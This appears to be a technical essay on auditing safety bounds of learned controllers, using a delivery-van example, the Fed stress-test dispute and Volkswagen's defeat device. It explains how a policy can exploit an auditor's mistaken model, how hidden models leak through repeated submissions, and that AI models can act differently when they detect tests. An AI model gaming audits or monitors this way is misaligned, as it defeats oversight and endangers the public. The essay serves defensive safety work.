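A developer who trains against the auditor's model looks for the highest-reward policy that passes the audit, and some of that reward can come from mistakes in the model. If the auditor underestimates how often a situation occurs, a policy can take most of its risks in that situation. The audit then shows an accident rate within the bound while the real rate is above it. The developer doesn't have to intend this, because ordinary optimisation finds such policies.

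### Serving two principals who disagree

The mathematics comes from a different problem. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies a machine that acts for two *principals*, people or organisations with different goals and different beliefs about the world. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy gives one principal more without giving the other less, by each principal's own estimate. If the principals share their beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their interests, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights are not enough when beliefs differ.

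In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9\times30=27$. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour, and no fixed weights can give both of them 27. But they can't both be right, and the bet always produces a total value of 30, while sharing produces 40.

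Let $h$ be the history so far, and let $P_1(h)$ and $P_2(h)$ be the probabilities that the two principals' models gave to the observations in it, given the machine's actions. According to the theorem, a full-memory policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that, after every history, the policy maximises

$$w_1P_1(h)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid h]+w_2P_2(h)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid h]$$

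where $U_1$ and $U_2$ measure what each principal wants. The machine thus judges each principal's interests on that principal's own model, and gives them more weight the better that model predicted the observations. With equal starting weights, a red cake makes Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's, so she gets all of it. The proof uses the convexity that full-memory policies bring and then applies Bayes' rule.

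Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. In an audit, this assumption does not yet hold if the developer and auditor disagree about something they could easily look up.

### What happens to the price of an accident

Critch and Russell do not discuss safety constraints, but one can derive a consequence for them from the theorem. Treat the developer as a principal who wants reward and the auditor as a principal who wants low cost. A policy that earns the most reward within the bound is then Pareto-optimal, or ties with one that is. Dividing the theorem's formula by the developer's weight and by $P_D(h)$ shows that, after history $h$, the policy maximises

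$$\mathbb{E}_D[R\mid h]-\lambda\,\frac{P_A(h)}{P_D(h)}\,\mathbb{E}_A[C\mid h]$$

Here $R$ and $C$ are the reward and cost still to come, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The fraction is the odds of the auditor's model against the developer's, which a full-memory policy also has to track in the two-model training problem.

The penalty for an accident is therefore $\lambda$ multiplied by these odds. If the auditor's model gave the observations a fifth of the probability that the developer's model gave them, the penalty falls to a fifth of $\lambda$. If the auditor's model ruled them out, the penalty is zero, and from then on the policy pursues reward without regard to safety. This happens because accidents that follow an observation the auditor considers rare add very little to the auditor's average. If the auditor's model gave the observations a higher probability than the developer's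 model did, the penalty rises above $\lambda$ and the policy becomes more careful.

Whichever model is right, the constraint weakens after any observation that the auditor's model predicted less well than the developer's did, even if the observation has nothing to do with danger.

### The fleet in the rain

Suppose the software can detect rain, which affects neither accidents nor rewards. The auditor expects rain on 10% of days and the developer on 50%. An auditor could easily leave the rain figure unchecked, because it doesn't affect the accident rate of a policy that ignores the weather.

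Let $f_r$ and $f_d$ be the shares of trips by the fast road in rainy and in dry weather. The auditor's limit of 4/9 applies to their average on the auditor's model:

$$0.1\,f_r+0.9\,f_d\le\tfrac49$$

The developer expects to earn $6+4\,(0.5\,f_r+0.5\,f_d)$ per trip. Moving 1% of rainy trips to the fast road adds as much to this as moving 1% of dry trips, but uses only a ninth as much of the auditor's allowance. The best policy therefore takes the fast road on every rainy trip and uses the remaining allowance to take it on 38% of dry trips.

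The general formula gives the same answer. With $\lambda\approx247$, the penalty for an accident is about 49 in rain, much too low to make the slow road worthwhile. In dry weather it is about 444, the penalty at which the policy can mix the two roads.

The auditor calculates an accident rate of 1% in rain and 0.444% in dry weather, for an average of $0.1\times1\%+0.9\times0.444\%$, or exactly 0.5%. The policy passes, and the developer expects a reward of 8.77 per trip instead of 7.78. But if the developer is right about the rain and the auditor is right about the accidents, the true rate is 0.72%. With the real roads' accident rates, the overall rate would be 2.14%, compared with 1.44% under the policy that ignores the weather.

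If the auditor is right about the rain, the developer's reward is 7.78, the same as if it had ignored the weather. The auditor gains nothing in that case, because the accident rate is 0.5% under either policy. Alice and Bob both stood to gain from their bet, but in the audit only the developer does, while people on the road bear the extra risk.

The loophole grows with the length of the record the policy can use. Suppose the software sees the weather of the last ten days, and both parties treat the days as independent. Two or more rainy days in ten have a probability of only 26% under the auditor's model but are almost certain under the developer's. A policy can send every van by the fast road after such a record, and 47% of vans after a record with exactly one rainy day, and the auditor will still calculate an accident rate of 0.5%. If it really rains on half of all days, 99.4% of trips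 use the fast road and the accident rate is 0.99%, so the audit has had almost no effect.

The risk-budget shield has the same weakness, since its budgets only have to average out under the auditor's model. It would allow a van a risk of 1% in rain and 0.44% in dry weather. The simpler shield caps the risk of each action, so a policy can't offset a higher risk in rain with a lower one in dry weather. This strictness seemed to waste reward only while the auditor's frequencies were assumed to be correct.

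### Requiring the bound after every observation

The most direct remedy is a *conditional bound*, which has to hold after every history and not just on average over all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_A[C\mid h]\le d\quad\text{for every history } h$$

The probability $P_A(h)$ does not appear here, so a wrong estimate of the chance of rain cannot loosen the constraint. The firm may send at most 4/9 of trips by the fast road in rain and at most 4/9 in dry weather. Its reward returns to 7.78. If the auditor is right about the two roads, the accident rate is at most 0.5% however often it rains.

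A conditional bound also forbids some harmless averaging. In the earlier example with urgent parcels, the firm earned 9.56 per trip by reserving the fast road for them. An urgent parcel then has an accident risk of 0.9%, which breaks the conditional bound, and the best permitted reward falls to 7.78. If both sides agree that half the parcels are urgent, giving up this reward does not improve safety.

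Some situations are also dangerous through nobody's fault. The van that just met the bound when starting from a clear road has a 0.744% accident risk once it is too close to the vehicle in front. To meet a conditional bound, it would have to brake about 86% of the time there instead of 80%. If the van is already skidding, perhaps no policy could meet the bound.

An auditor can reduce both losses by conditioning only on what is in dispute. The bound would then have to hold separately for rainy and dry days, but could still be averaged over parcels and over distances to the vehicle in front. To find out what is in dispute, the auditor has to compare its model's frequencies with the developer's.

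On longer tasks, a conditional bound on total future cost only partly closes the loophole. Suppose a job lasts ten days and the auditor limits the expected number of accidents over the remaining days to 0.01. A policy takes a risk $r$ on each rainy day and none on dry days. If it rains on the first day, the auditor counts $r$ for that day and $0.1\,r$ for each of the next nine, so the policy passes with $r=0.01/1.9$, or about 0.53%. If it actually rains on half of the days, the expected number of accidents is about 0.026, more than twice the limit. A bound on the average at the start would have allowed 0.05. The policy gains because the auditor underestimates the chance of rain on future days and repeats the mistake each day. A separate limit of 0.001 for each day would prevent this but leave the policy less flexibility.

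### Uncertainty sets and restricted policies

An auditor who is unsure how often it rains can instead require the average bound to hold for a range of rain frequencies. A range from 10% to 50% includes the developer's figure, and the developer can no longer gain by treating rainy days differently. With a range from 10% to 30%, part of the loophole remains. The best policy still sends all trips by the fast road in rain, but only 21% of trips in dry weather.

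A narrower version combines the auditor's accident rates with the developer's weather probabilities and requires the bound to hold on this hybrid as well as on the auditor's own model. This takes little extra work and allows for the possibility that the developer has better weather data. But the auditor has to make sure that the developer hands over the probabilities it really uses. If the developer expects rain on half of all days but reports 10%, its system can again meet the bound by betting against the auditor's model.

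Another option is to restrict the policy. A ban on memory would stop the policy from using the ten-day record, but the smaller loophole would remain because today's weather is part of the current state. To close it, the auditor has to remove the weather from the software's inputs. This is harmless if weather really is irrelevant, but if roads can be icy, it removes the information that let the software with a thermometer earn 9.6 within the bound. A ban on memory also brings back the duality gap and the traps that make training harder, and it is difficult to enforce on a system that can leave itself notes or otherwise store information in its surroundings.

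| Rule | Developer's expected reward | Accident rate if it rains on half of days | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bound, policy sees ten days of weather | 9.98 | 0.99% | Almost no protection |
| Average bound, policy sees today's weather | 8.77 | 0.72% | The loophole remains |
| Average bound, for rain on 10% to 30% of days | 8.41 | 0.64% | The range misses the true figure |
| Average bound, for rain on 10% to 50% of days | 7.78 | 0.50% | Somebody has to choose a wide enough range |
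| Bound after every observation | 7.78 | 0.50% | It forbids some harmless averaging |
| No weather among the inputs | 7.78 | 0.50% | The software cannot avoid ice |

The accident rates in the table apply if the auditor is right about the two roads. For a single disputed quantity such as rain, the wide range seems the best choice, because it lets the firm still use urgency and other information that both sides agree on. Where the system observes hundreds of things and nobody can list the disputed ones, a limit at every step is safer, even though it reduces reward more.

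The easiest step is to settle the disagreement before the audit. Weather services have kept rainfall records for decades, and two parties who both consult them will have little left to disagree about, and so little to bet on.

### Withholding the auditor's model

The loophole exists only if the training process has access to the auditor's rain figure, directly or through repeated tests. A firm that doesn't know the figure has no reason to treat rainy days differently. Keeping the auditor's model secret is therefore another remedy, and it also protects against errors the auditor hasn't noticed.

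But secrecy can also hurt honest developers. Suppose the firm knows only that the auditor puts the accident rate on the fast road at either 1% or 2%, with equal probability, and that a failed audit keeps the vans in the depot. Sending 4/9 of trips by the fast road would pass only if the auditor's figure is 1%, so the firm expects to earn half of 7.78, or 3.89, per trip. Sending 21% that way passes in both cases and earns 6.84, so the firm will choose this more cautious policy. If the auditor's figure is in fact 1%, the firm then earns 0.94 less per trip than it could have, a loss the auditor did not intend.

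Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse this trade-off for banks. In their theory, revealing the regulator's model leads banks to game the test, but keeping it secret can make them invest too little in socially desirable assets for fear of failing. The regulator can correct this underinvestment by making the test easier. Some disclosure may still be better, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does little damage. In a summary for Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), they explain that the bank in their setting is better than the regulator at identifying and measuring risk. Most developers probably have the same advantage over their auditors.

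Secrecy also rules out much of what earlier sections recommended. A developer cannot train a system to meet a bound under a model it has never seen, build a shield from that model, or supply a certificate for it. Verdicts also leak information about the hidden model. If the firm knows the auditor's accident rates and may resubmit freely, it can vary the share of fast trips in dry weather and see which versions pass. About six submissions would reveal the auditor's rain figure to within one percentage point.

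### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's stress tests

The US Federal Reserve has argued over these points for years, and in September 2026 it decided in favour of disclosure. Every year the Fed tests whether large banks have enough capital to get through a severe recession. It feeds each bank's data into its own twenty-one models, and since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital the bank must hold. The Fed's stated principles include keeping its projections independent of the banks' own. Its models therefore correspond to the auditor's model and a bank's portfolio to the policy.

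Until 2025, the Fed published the general structure of the models and their key variables, but not enough detail for a bank to reproduce the results. Banking trade groups sued in December 2024. In a statement carried by Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the plaintiffs said the test violated due process and the law on how US agencies make rules. They also said flawed and opaque models caused needless swings in capital requirements, which made credit scarcer and more expensive.

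In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the equations, variables and coefficients of every model, and inviting comments each year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. According to a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, this would let banks plan better, outsiders find mistakes, and investors judge a bank's risks more accurately, and it would give the public more reason to trust the test.

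The formal proposal, the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), concedes that banks could also use the models to choose exposures that minimise their capital requirements. Risks could then build up where the models capture them poorly. Banks might all move into the same assets, and they might rely on the Fed's models instead of their own, which the proposal calls a "model monoculture". The Fed still concluded that the benefits justified the costs.

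Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, voted against the changes at each stage. In *Statement on Stress Test Proposal*, Barr (2025) argued that banks that know where the models underestimate risk can lower their capital requirements without becoming much safer. He suggested separating the test from binding capital requirements, so that the Fed could keep changing it, and raising the requirements to compensate. Six months later, in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) gave the example of temporary hedges that reduce losses in the test but that banks could not realistically maintain in a crisis. He also expected banks to object to models that are too strict and keep quiet about those that are too lenient. He noted that the Fed could not take the details back if disclosure turned out to be a mistake.

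Both sides cite history or logic more than measurement. Barr points to the US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies that nearly collapsed in 2008, which took more than five years to get its stress-test models through public comment and then never updated them. According to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, the law had required the regulator to disclose its model in full, and its tests never exposed the companies' enormous shortage of capital. The blog treats this as gaming. It seems stronger evidence that a published model goes stale, since a model that nobody updates can miss a housing crash without anyone exploiting it.

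The Fed shows some sign of the same slowness. Its board decided to keep banks' capital buffers at their old levels while the new process got under way. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented because he wanted buffers that reflect the banks' current risks.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, disagrees and calls the worries about gaming misplaced or significantly overstated. A statement from the House Financial Services Committee argues that if disclosure lets banks do better on the test without reducing their risks, the weakness lies in the models. That is true, but it doesn't make disclosure safe. Every model has weaknesses, and the rain example requires only one wrong number about something that has no effect on accidents. The argument better supports publishing models early, so critics can find the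 weaknesses before anybody has much to gain from them.

The cost of gaming remains unknown. Barr complained that the proposal predicts more gaming but includes no estimate of its effect on capital.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it had finalised the changes. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board voted 6–1. The final rules largely follow the proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, and from 2028 the Fed will average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total. Barr opposed them again and said they would significantly weaken the test. Hill (2026) reported in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*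 that the trade groups have since told the court they are dropping their suit.

The Fed kept some protection against gaming. Under the proposal, the test uses each bank's balance sheet as of 30 September, and the Fed publishes the draft scenarios about two weeks later, when it is too late for banks to adjust. The drawback is that the balance sheets are a quarter older than before. For banks with large trading businesses, the Fed also proposed to choose the date of a simulated market shock from a whole year instead of five months, which makes it harder for them to make their books look safer just for that date. The final rules test these banks against two market shocks and count the larger loss, so the Fed has in effect adopted a small uncertainty set.

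An auditor of learned controllers could copy the first of these ideas by publishing its accident rates, which the developer needs to make the controller safe, and withholding the rain frequency until the developer has submitted a final policy. Full disclosure is probably riskier for such systems than for banks. Rearranging a bank's portfolio takes time and money, while a training run can try millions of policies against a published model with very little of either.

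### Emissions tests for cars

For decades, car makers have been able to optimise their cars for a fully published test. Until 2017, the official European test ran each new model on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, real carbon dioxide emissions from new cars exceeded the official figures by less than 10% in 2001 and by about 40% in 2015. Much of the gap came from legal choices, such as using technology that saves more fuel in the test than on the road.

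In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had illegally installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully only during tests, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

This is the most extreme form of the history-weighted constraint. Let $h$ be the car's recent record of speed and steering. Nobody turns the steering wheel during a test on rollers, so a record with turns in it has $P_A(h)=0$, and the penalty on emissions drops to zero. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their rule deliberately, but an optimiser given the same signals and test could arrive at it without anyone intending it. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

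A secret pattern of speeds would have made legal tuning harder, but it would not have stopped Volkswagen, because the steering wheel stays still on rollers whatever the pattern. After the scandal, the EPA told car makers that it would add tests, without saying what they would be. From 2017 the European Union also required tests on public roads with portable instruments. The data a car records in a road test is much more like that from ordinary driving, so its software has far less to distinguish the test from normal use.

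## Monitoring whether the auditor's model still holds

Once a system is in use, its records show how the deployment environment behaves, which no earlier check could do. A monitor compares these records with the auditor's model. A single observation can refute a model under which it is impossible. If the model only makes observations more or less likely, the monitor has to accumulate evidence, sometimes over several accidents.

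### Turning a model into a test

Suppose the auditor's model assumes that a van with its brakes fully on slows at some steady rate $b$ between 6 and 8 m/s². The monitor reads position and speed at the start of a short interval $t$, and again at the end. Solving the equations of motion gives the readings that the model allows:

$$v'=v-bt,\qquad p'=p+vt-\tfrac12 bt^2\qquad\text{for some } b \text{ between 6 and 8}$$

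The monitor cannot see $b$, so the next step is to eliminate it:

$$6t\le v-v'\le 8t,\qquad p'-p=\frac{(v+v')\,t}{2}$$

This test contains only measured quantities, so a computer in the van can run it many times a second. If the van brakes fully from 20 m/s, its speed after a tenth of a second must be between 19.2 and 19.4 m/s. If the speed is still 19.8 m/s, the model is wrong about this road. A program called ModelPlex derives such tests from a formal model and proves that the model allows any observation that passes.

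*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines these tests with learning in a method called *justified speculative control*. The method starts from a model and a computer-checked proof that certain actions keep the system safe in that model. At each step, one monitor tests whether the last observation fits the model. If it does, a second monitor removes every action the proof does not cover, and the learner chooses freely among the rest. As long as every observation fits, the system never reaches an unsafe state, during training or afterwards.

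Once an observation contradicts the model, the method allows any action, because the proof that justified the list of approved actions no longer applies. That makes sense for a learner that has to carry on somehow, but an auditor would normally want a safe fallback. The fallback needs a justification that doesn't rely on the refuted model. For the van, that could be a proof that slowing down is safe at any braking rate above 1 m/s².

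The experiments used simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, Fulton and Platzer ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting positions. The policy trained with monitors never crashed, while an ordinary learner's policy crashed from 10,492 positions. But the monitored policy lost the car in front from 12,375 positions and followed it properly from only 473. The ordinary learner's policy followed it properly from just 72, so it was a weak baseline.

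They then shifted the cars' relative position at random, with a probability of 5%, so that the simulation no longer matched the model, a case no theorem covers. The monitored policies crashed from between three and seven starting positions, depending on how long they had trained. When the shifts had a probability of 50%, a variant that rewarded the learner for returning to situations the model describes crashed from 34 positions instead of 41.

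A fallback can also come too late. Suppose the van is 40 m from an obstacle when it brakes. Under the model, it needs at most 33 m to stop. But the road is icy, so the van slows at only 2 m/s² and needs 100 m. The monitor detects the ice within a tenth of a second, but the van still hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h. Briefly testing the brakes further back would have revealed the ice in time.

### Keeping several candidate models

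An auditor who foresees ice can include a model of it from the start. *Model update learning*, a 2019 method by Fulton and Platzer, keeps a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof. It allows only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and discards a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it.

Suppose the candidate models are a dry road, on which the van brakes at 6 to 8 m/s², a wet road (3 to 6 m/s²) and an icy road (1 to 3 m/s²). At 20 m/s the van must at first leave 200 m to stop, because the road may be icy. If a brake test gives 7 m/s², only the dry road remains and 33 m is enough. An active version of the method sometimes chooses informative actions like this test, provided they are safe under every candidate model. If every state has a safe action that distinguishes a wrong model from the true one, the method eventually discards the wrong model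 with probability 1.

Proving each candidate model safe from scratch would be slow, so Fulton and Platzer use *verification-preserving model updates*, which change a model and its proof together. One update turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, changes the controller so the vehicle keeps clear of the whole circle, and adds the missing steps to the proof. Other updates add a disturbance to the motion or learn simple equations of motion from data.

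The first test of the method was a cruise control simulation in which an unknown factor made the car accelerate or brake more or less than commanded. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes and earned more reward than justified speculative control, which had 204 crashes. In a second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian. The researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs do not cover the code that ran.

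The safety theorem assumes that an accurate model is among the candidates. The experiments met this condition by design, but a real road may not. If the van discards the icy model on a dry stretch and then reaches a patch of ice, the next hard braking contradicts the only model left, and none remain. The algorithm as printed allows an action if it is safe on every remaining model. With no models remaining, every action meets that condition, so the method places no limits on the van when none of its models fits the road. An auditor should require the fallback whenever the set is empty. It also helps to restore all the candidates at the start of each new stretch of road, as Fulton and Platzer did between the intersection and the pedestrian crossing.

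The method also requires at least one action that is safe under every candidate model. If braking causes a rear-end collision under one model and not braking causes a collision under another, the method can't identify a safe action. Exact tests also require error-free measurements, because one bad reading can eliminate the true model.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, allow for noisy readings by replacing the list of candidates with bounds on unknown quantities. Their shield works from the current bounds and permits more as they tighten. In one example, a train runs on track of unknown slope. Let $f(x)$ be the extra acceleration from the slope at position $x$, which changes by at most $k$ per metre, and let $\omega_i$ be a measurement of it at $x_i$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1,

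$$f(x)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\big(\omega_i+k|x-x_i|\big)+\sigma z_\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

except with probability $\varepsilon$, where $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations that normal noise exceeds with that probability. With $\sigma$ at 0.2 m/s² and $\varepsilon$ at one in a hundred million, a single measurement needs a noise margin of 1.12 m/s², while 25 equally weighted ones need 0.22.

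The total probability of error has a fixed limit, such as one in a million, and each new bound uses up part of it. When too little is left, the shield keeps its old bounds. Feng and colleagues also forbid the system from choosing measurements by their values or reusing a measurement in a later control step. Otherwise the system could measure the slope many times and keep only the most convenient reading.

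These bounds apply to quantities assumed to be constant, such as brake strength, and they can only tighten. If the brakes wear out, an old measurement can leave the shield too permissive, so an auditor still needs a separate test of whether such a quantity has changed.

### Accident rates need many trips

No single trip can refute an accident rate of 0.5%. On real roads, the fleet policy that just passed the audit has a rate of 1.44%, and the monitor has to tell the two apart. After $n$ trips with $k$ accidents, the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of that record at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

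$$\Lambda_n=\left(\frac{0.0144}{0.005}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.9856}{0.995}\right)^{n-k}$$

Each accident multiplies the ratio by 2.88, and each trip without one multiplies it by about 0.9905. In logarithms these are a gain of 1.058 and a loss of 0.0095. If the true rate is 1.44%, the average gain per trip is

$$0.0144\times1.058-0.9856\times0.0095\approx0.0059$$

An evidence ratio of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3.0. Dividing that by 0.0059 gives roughly 510 trips, in which the vans have about seven accidents. The true average is about 575 trips and eight accidents, because the last accident usually takes the ratio past 20.

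A busy fleet might make 510 trips in a day. The seven accidents are a bigger problem, because that number depends mainly on the ratio between the two rates and hardly falls when accidents are rarer.

| What the monitor counts | Rate on the model | Real rate | Trips to reach 20 to 1 | Accidents in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in the fleet | 0.5% | 1.44% | 510 | 7 |
| Accidents in a much safer system | 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 2.3 million | 7 |
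| Trips with hard braking in the fleet | 10% | 29% | 21 | 0.3 |

If an accident can kill, seven accidents are far too many to wait for. Monitors therefore also track *precursors*, more common events that tend to come before accidents. If hard braking is almost three times as common as the model predicts, it takes 21 trips on average to detect the difference, and most fleets would not have had an accident by then.

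A precursor is useful only if the auditor's model gives its frequency and it is linked to accidents. Hard braking may become more frequent just because there are more traffic lights. A van can also slide into another on ice without slowing sharply enough to count as hard braking. If the developer trains the software to avoid hard braking, it may learn to brake too gently in an emergency. The auditor should therefore keep counting accidents, even though that evidence comes slowly.

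### Tests that may be read at any time

A regulator will want to check the results every day and act as soon as they are bad enough. Ordinary statistical tests do not allow this. A test with a 5% error rate, repeated after every trip without limit, is almost certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

The likelihood ratio avoids this problem. If the accident rate really is 0.5%, the average factor for the next trip is

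$$0.005\times\frac{0.0144}{0.005}+0.995\times\frac{0.9856}{0.995}=1$$

so the ratio starts at 1 and has no tendency to rise. By the same argument that makes a supermartingale a safety certificate, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. This holds however long the monitor runs and however often anybody looks at it. It also holds if the true rate is below 0.5%, because the average factor is then less than 1.

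The auditor rarely knows which higher rate to test for. A test for 1.44% is poor at detecting smaller problems, because any real rate below about 0.89% counts on average as evidence for the model. The auditor can instead average the ratios for several rates, such as 0.7%, 1%, 1.44% and 3%, and still keep the 5% guarantee. The average reaches 20 no later than when one of the four ratios reaches 80, which takes the fleet about 240 more trips.

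Roads also change, and the monitor can be slow to detect a change that comes late. If the model is correct for 10,000 trips, the logarithm of the ratio falls to about −42. If the accident rate then jumps to 1.44%, the monitor would need about 7,600 more trips and 109 accidents to raise an alarm. Resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it drops below 1 removes this delay, but makes an eventual false alarm certain. The auditor could instead start a new test each time the certificate is renewed. The chance of at least one false alarm then grows with every renewal, so the auditor may prefer a higher threshold for each test.

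### Learning enough before an irreversible action

A system that adapts in use must gather evidence before relying on it, as the van on ice should have done. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, asks whether this is possible. *Commitment* is the first action that leaves no safe way to continue under some initially plausible model. The system can't justify taking that action with evidence it gains only afterward.

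In Saligrama's main example, a machine earns more the harder it runs. If it is worn, running at power $u$ uses up $\theta u^2$ of a heat reserve $d_0$, and the reserve must not run out. If it is healthy, running uses up nothing. The only evidence is a sensor reading of $\theta u$ for a worn machine or 0 for a healthy one, plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Until it commits, the machine has to stay within the worn machine's reserve, so the squares of all its power settings add up to at most $d_0/\theta$. The average log-likelihood ratio that it can collect is then at most

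$$\frac{\theta^2}{2\sigma^2}\times\frac{d_0}{\theta}=\frac{\theta d_0}{2\sigma^2}$$

This limit does not grow, however long it waits. With $\theta=\sigma=1$ and $d_0=2$, the limit is 1, while evidence of 20 to 1 requires $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. Saligrama allows a violation with probability $1/T^2$ over $T$ steps, so a run of 1,000 steps requires evidence of a million to one, or $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$. A healthy machine would earn 1,000 over that run at full power, but at most 45 if it stayed within the worn machine's reserve. Over long runs, every policy that is safe for both machines loses at least 18% of the extra reward on a healthy machine.

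Changing the machine can remove this limit, but a better statistical method can't. If the reserve recovers by 0.1 per step, the machine can collect enough evidence for the 1,000-step run in about 260 steps. Adding a sensor that measures the remaining reserve also removes the limit. After one short, safe test, a worn machine has less reserve than a healthy one, and the system can stand idle and keep measuring until it has enough evidence to tell which it is. An auditor could therefore require a particular sensor before approving a system that adapts.

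Safe operation is sometimes informative in itself. In another example, a vehicle repeatedly brakes before a wall with brakes of unknown strength. If it sets its speed using the lower end of a confidence range for brake strength that stays valid over time, it remains safe and gradually approaches the best possible speed. If it uses the average of its measurements instead, it overruns on half of all later attempts, and more measurements make the overruns shorter but not less frequent.

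Saligrama also gives a statistical way to discard candidates. In a simulation, one of eight components had a fault, and the controller could safely make 36 noisy inspections. It ruled out a component only when the evidence against a fault there reached a million to one. On average, 3.6 components remained, and the controller identified the exact component in about 11% of trials. With the shorter list, it still recovered about 28% of the gap in reward between a controller with no information and one that knows the fault's location.

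The theorem shows when adaptation must fall short, but plentiful information does not guarantee success. Saligrama proves recovery only for a single unknown number for which lower estimates are always more cautious, and for tasks that return to the same starting point. The safety guarantee again covers only models in the initial set. The theorem does not cover limits that allow a total number of violations, since a system can use some of those violations to learn.

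### Alarms, suspensions and revised models

An alarm has no effect unless somebody has to act on it. The fleet earns 7.78 per trip under its certificate but would earn about 6.43 if the auditor had the true accident rates, so if only the firm sees the alarms, it has a reason to explain them away. The auditor should receive the trip records directly and run the test itself. The firm should see the same results so that it can react quickly.

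The records also have to be complete. If the true accident rate is 1.44% but the firm reports only half its accidents, the apparent rate is 0.72%. That is below 0.89%, so the test for 1.44% would on average count the record as evidence for the model. Police or insurance records would reveal the unreported accidents, and a penalty for missing reports may do more for safety than a better test.

The certificate should state in advance what suspends it. Otherwise the parties will argue about the threshold when they know who would lose. A threshold of 100 to 1 instead of 20 to 1 cuts the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1%, but it delays a real alarm by about 270 trips, with four more accidents in that time. The right choice depends on the fallback. The vans can move to the slow road at a cost of 1.78 per trip, so a low threshold is sensible. Where stopping the system is itself dangerous, as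 with a power-grid controller, restricting it in stages would be better.

Some alarms do not warrant suspension. If the roads are safer than the model predicts, the model needs correcting but nobody is in danger. If a single reading contradicts a physical model, the system should switch to its fallback at once, but engineers should check the sensor before the auditor withdraws the certificate. The auditor also needs to find out which number in the model is wrong, because a count of all accidents does not show whether the error is in the number for the fast road or the slow one.

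Suspending use of the fast road can cut off the evidence needed to lift the suspension, because the fleet collects no data on that road while every van takes the slow one. The auditor could use other drivers' records for the fast road or allow a few trial trips. If the slow road's rate is 0.2%, about 6% of trips could use the fast road and the overall rate would stay within the bound, even if the fast road's rate were 5%.

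The developer will often propose a revised model first, since it has the most data and the most to gain. The auditor should still approve it, and should be stricter about changes that loosen the limits than about those that tighten them. A revision that raises the assumed accident rate can take effect immediately and be corrected later. If a revision would lower the rate, the parties should agree which data will count before they see the results, as Feng and colleagues require of their shield. The record that set off the alarm is a poor basis for estimating the new rate, because the test stops just after an accident and the rate up to that point tends to be too high.

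A new model also requires a new check of the policy. If the developer retrains the system to pass that check, the new policy may enter situations that the old one avoided. The monitor will have no evidence of whether the model holds in those situations, however many trips the fleet has completed.

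## Applying the check to general-purpose AI agents

Every check so far has required someone to write down what can follow from each action, which for the two roads meant two accident rates. Suppose the delivery firm replaces its route software with a general-purpose AI agent. The agent is a language model, a program that has learned from text to produce more text, connected to tools such as email, a web browser and the firm's booking system. It still chooses which road the vans take, but it also answers complaints, hires subcontractors and pays invoices. Neither the developer nor an auditor has an environment model against which to check a safety bound on all these actions.

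### What is missing

An environment model starts with a set of states, and for this agent the state includes every message it has read. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a message of 100 words can take $10^{500}$ forms. The auditor would have to group messages, much as Katz and colleagues group an aircraft's measurements into cells. Nearby measurements usually mean similar situations, but two messages that differ only by the word "not" can have opposite meanings.

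Nobody knows the transition probabilities either. If the agent offers a subcontractor a late job at a low price, the subcontractor might refuse, accept, or accept and then speed. Records of human dispatchers are only a rough guide, because people may treat an AI agent differently and change their behaviour as they get used to it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around automated cars, which would make an earlier safety record misleading.

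The harm a constraint limits is also harder to define. Accidents are easy to count, but bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it, and a false invoice only if an office pays it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A constraint could forbid advice that the AI itself "believes" is harmful, but the auditor would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Limiting something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, would give the agent a reason to make complaining harder.

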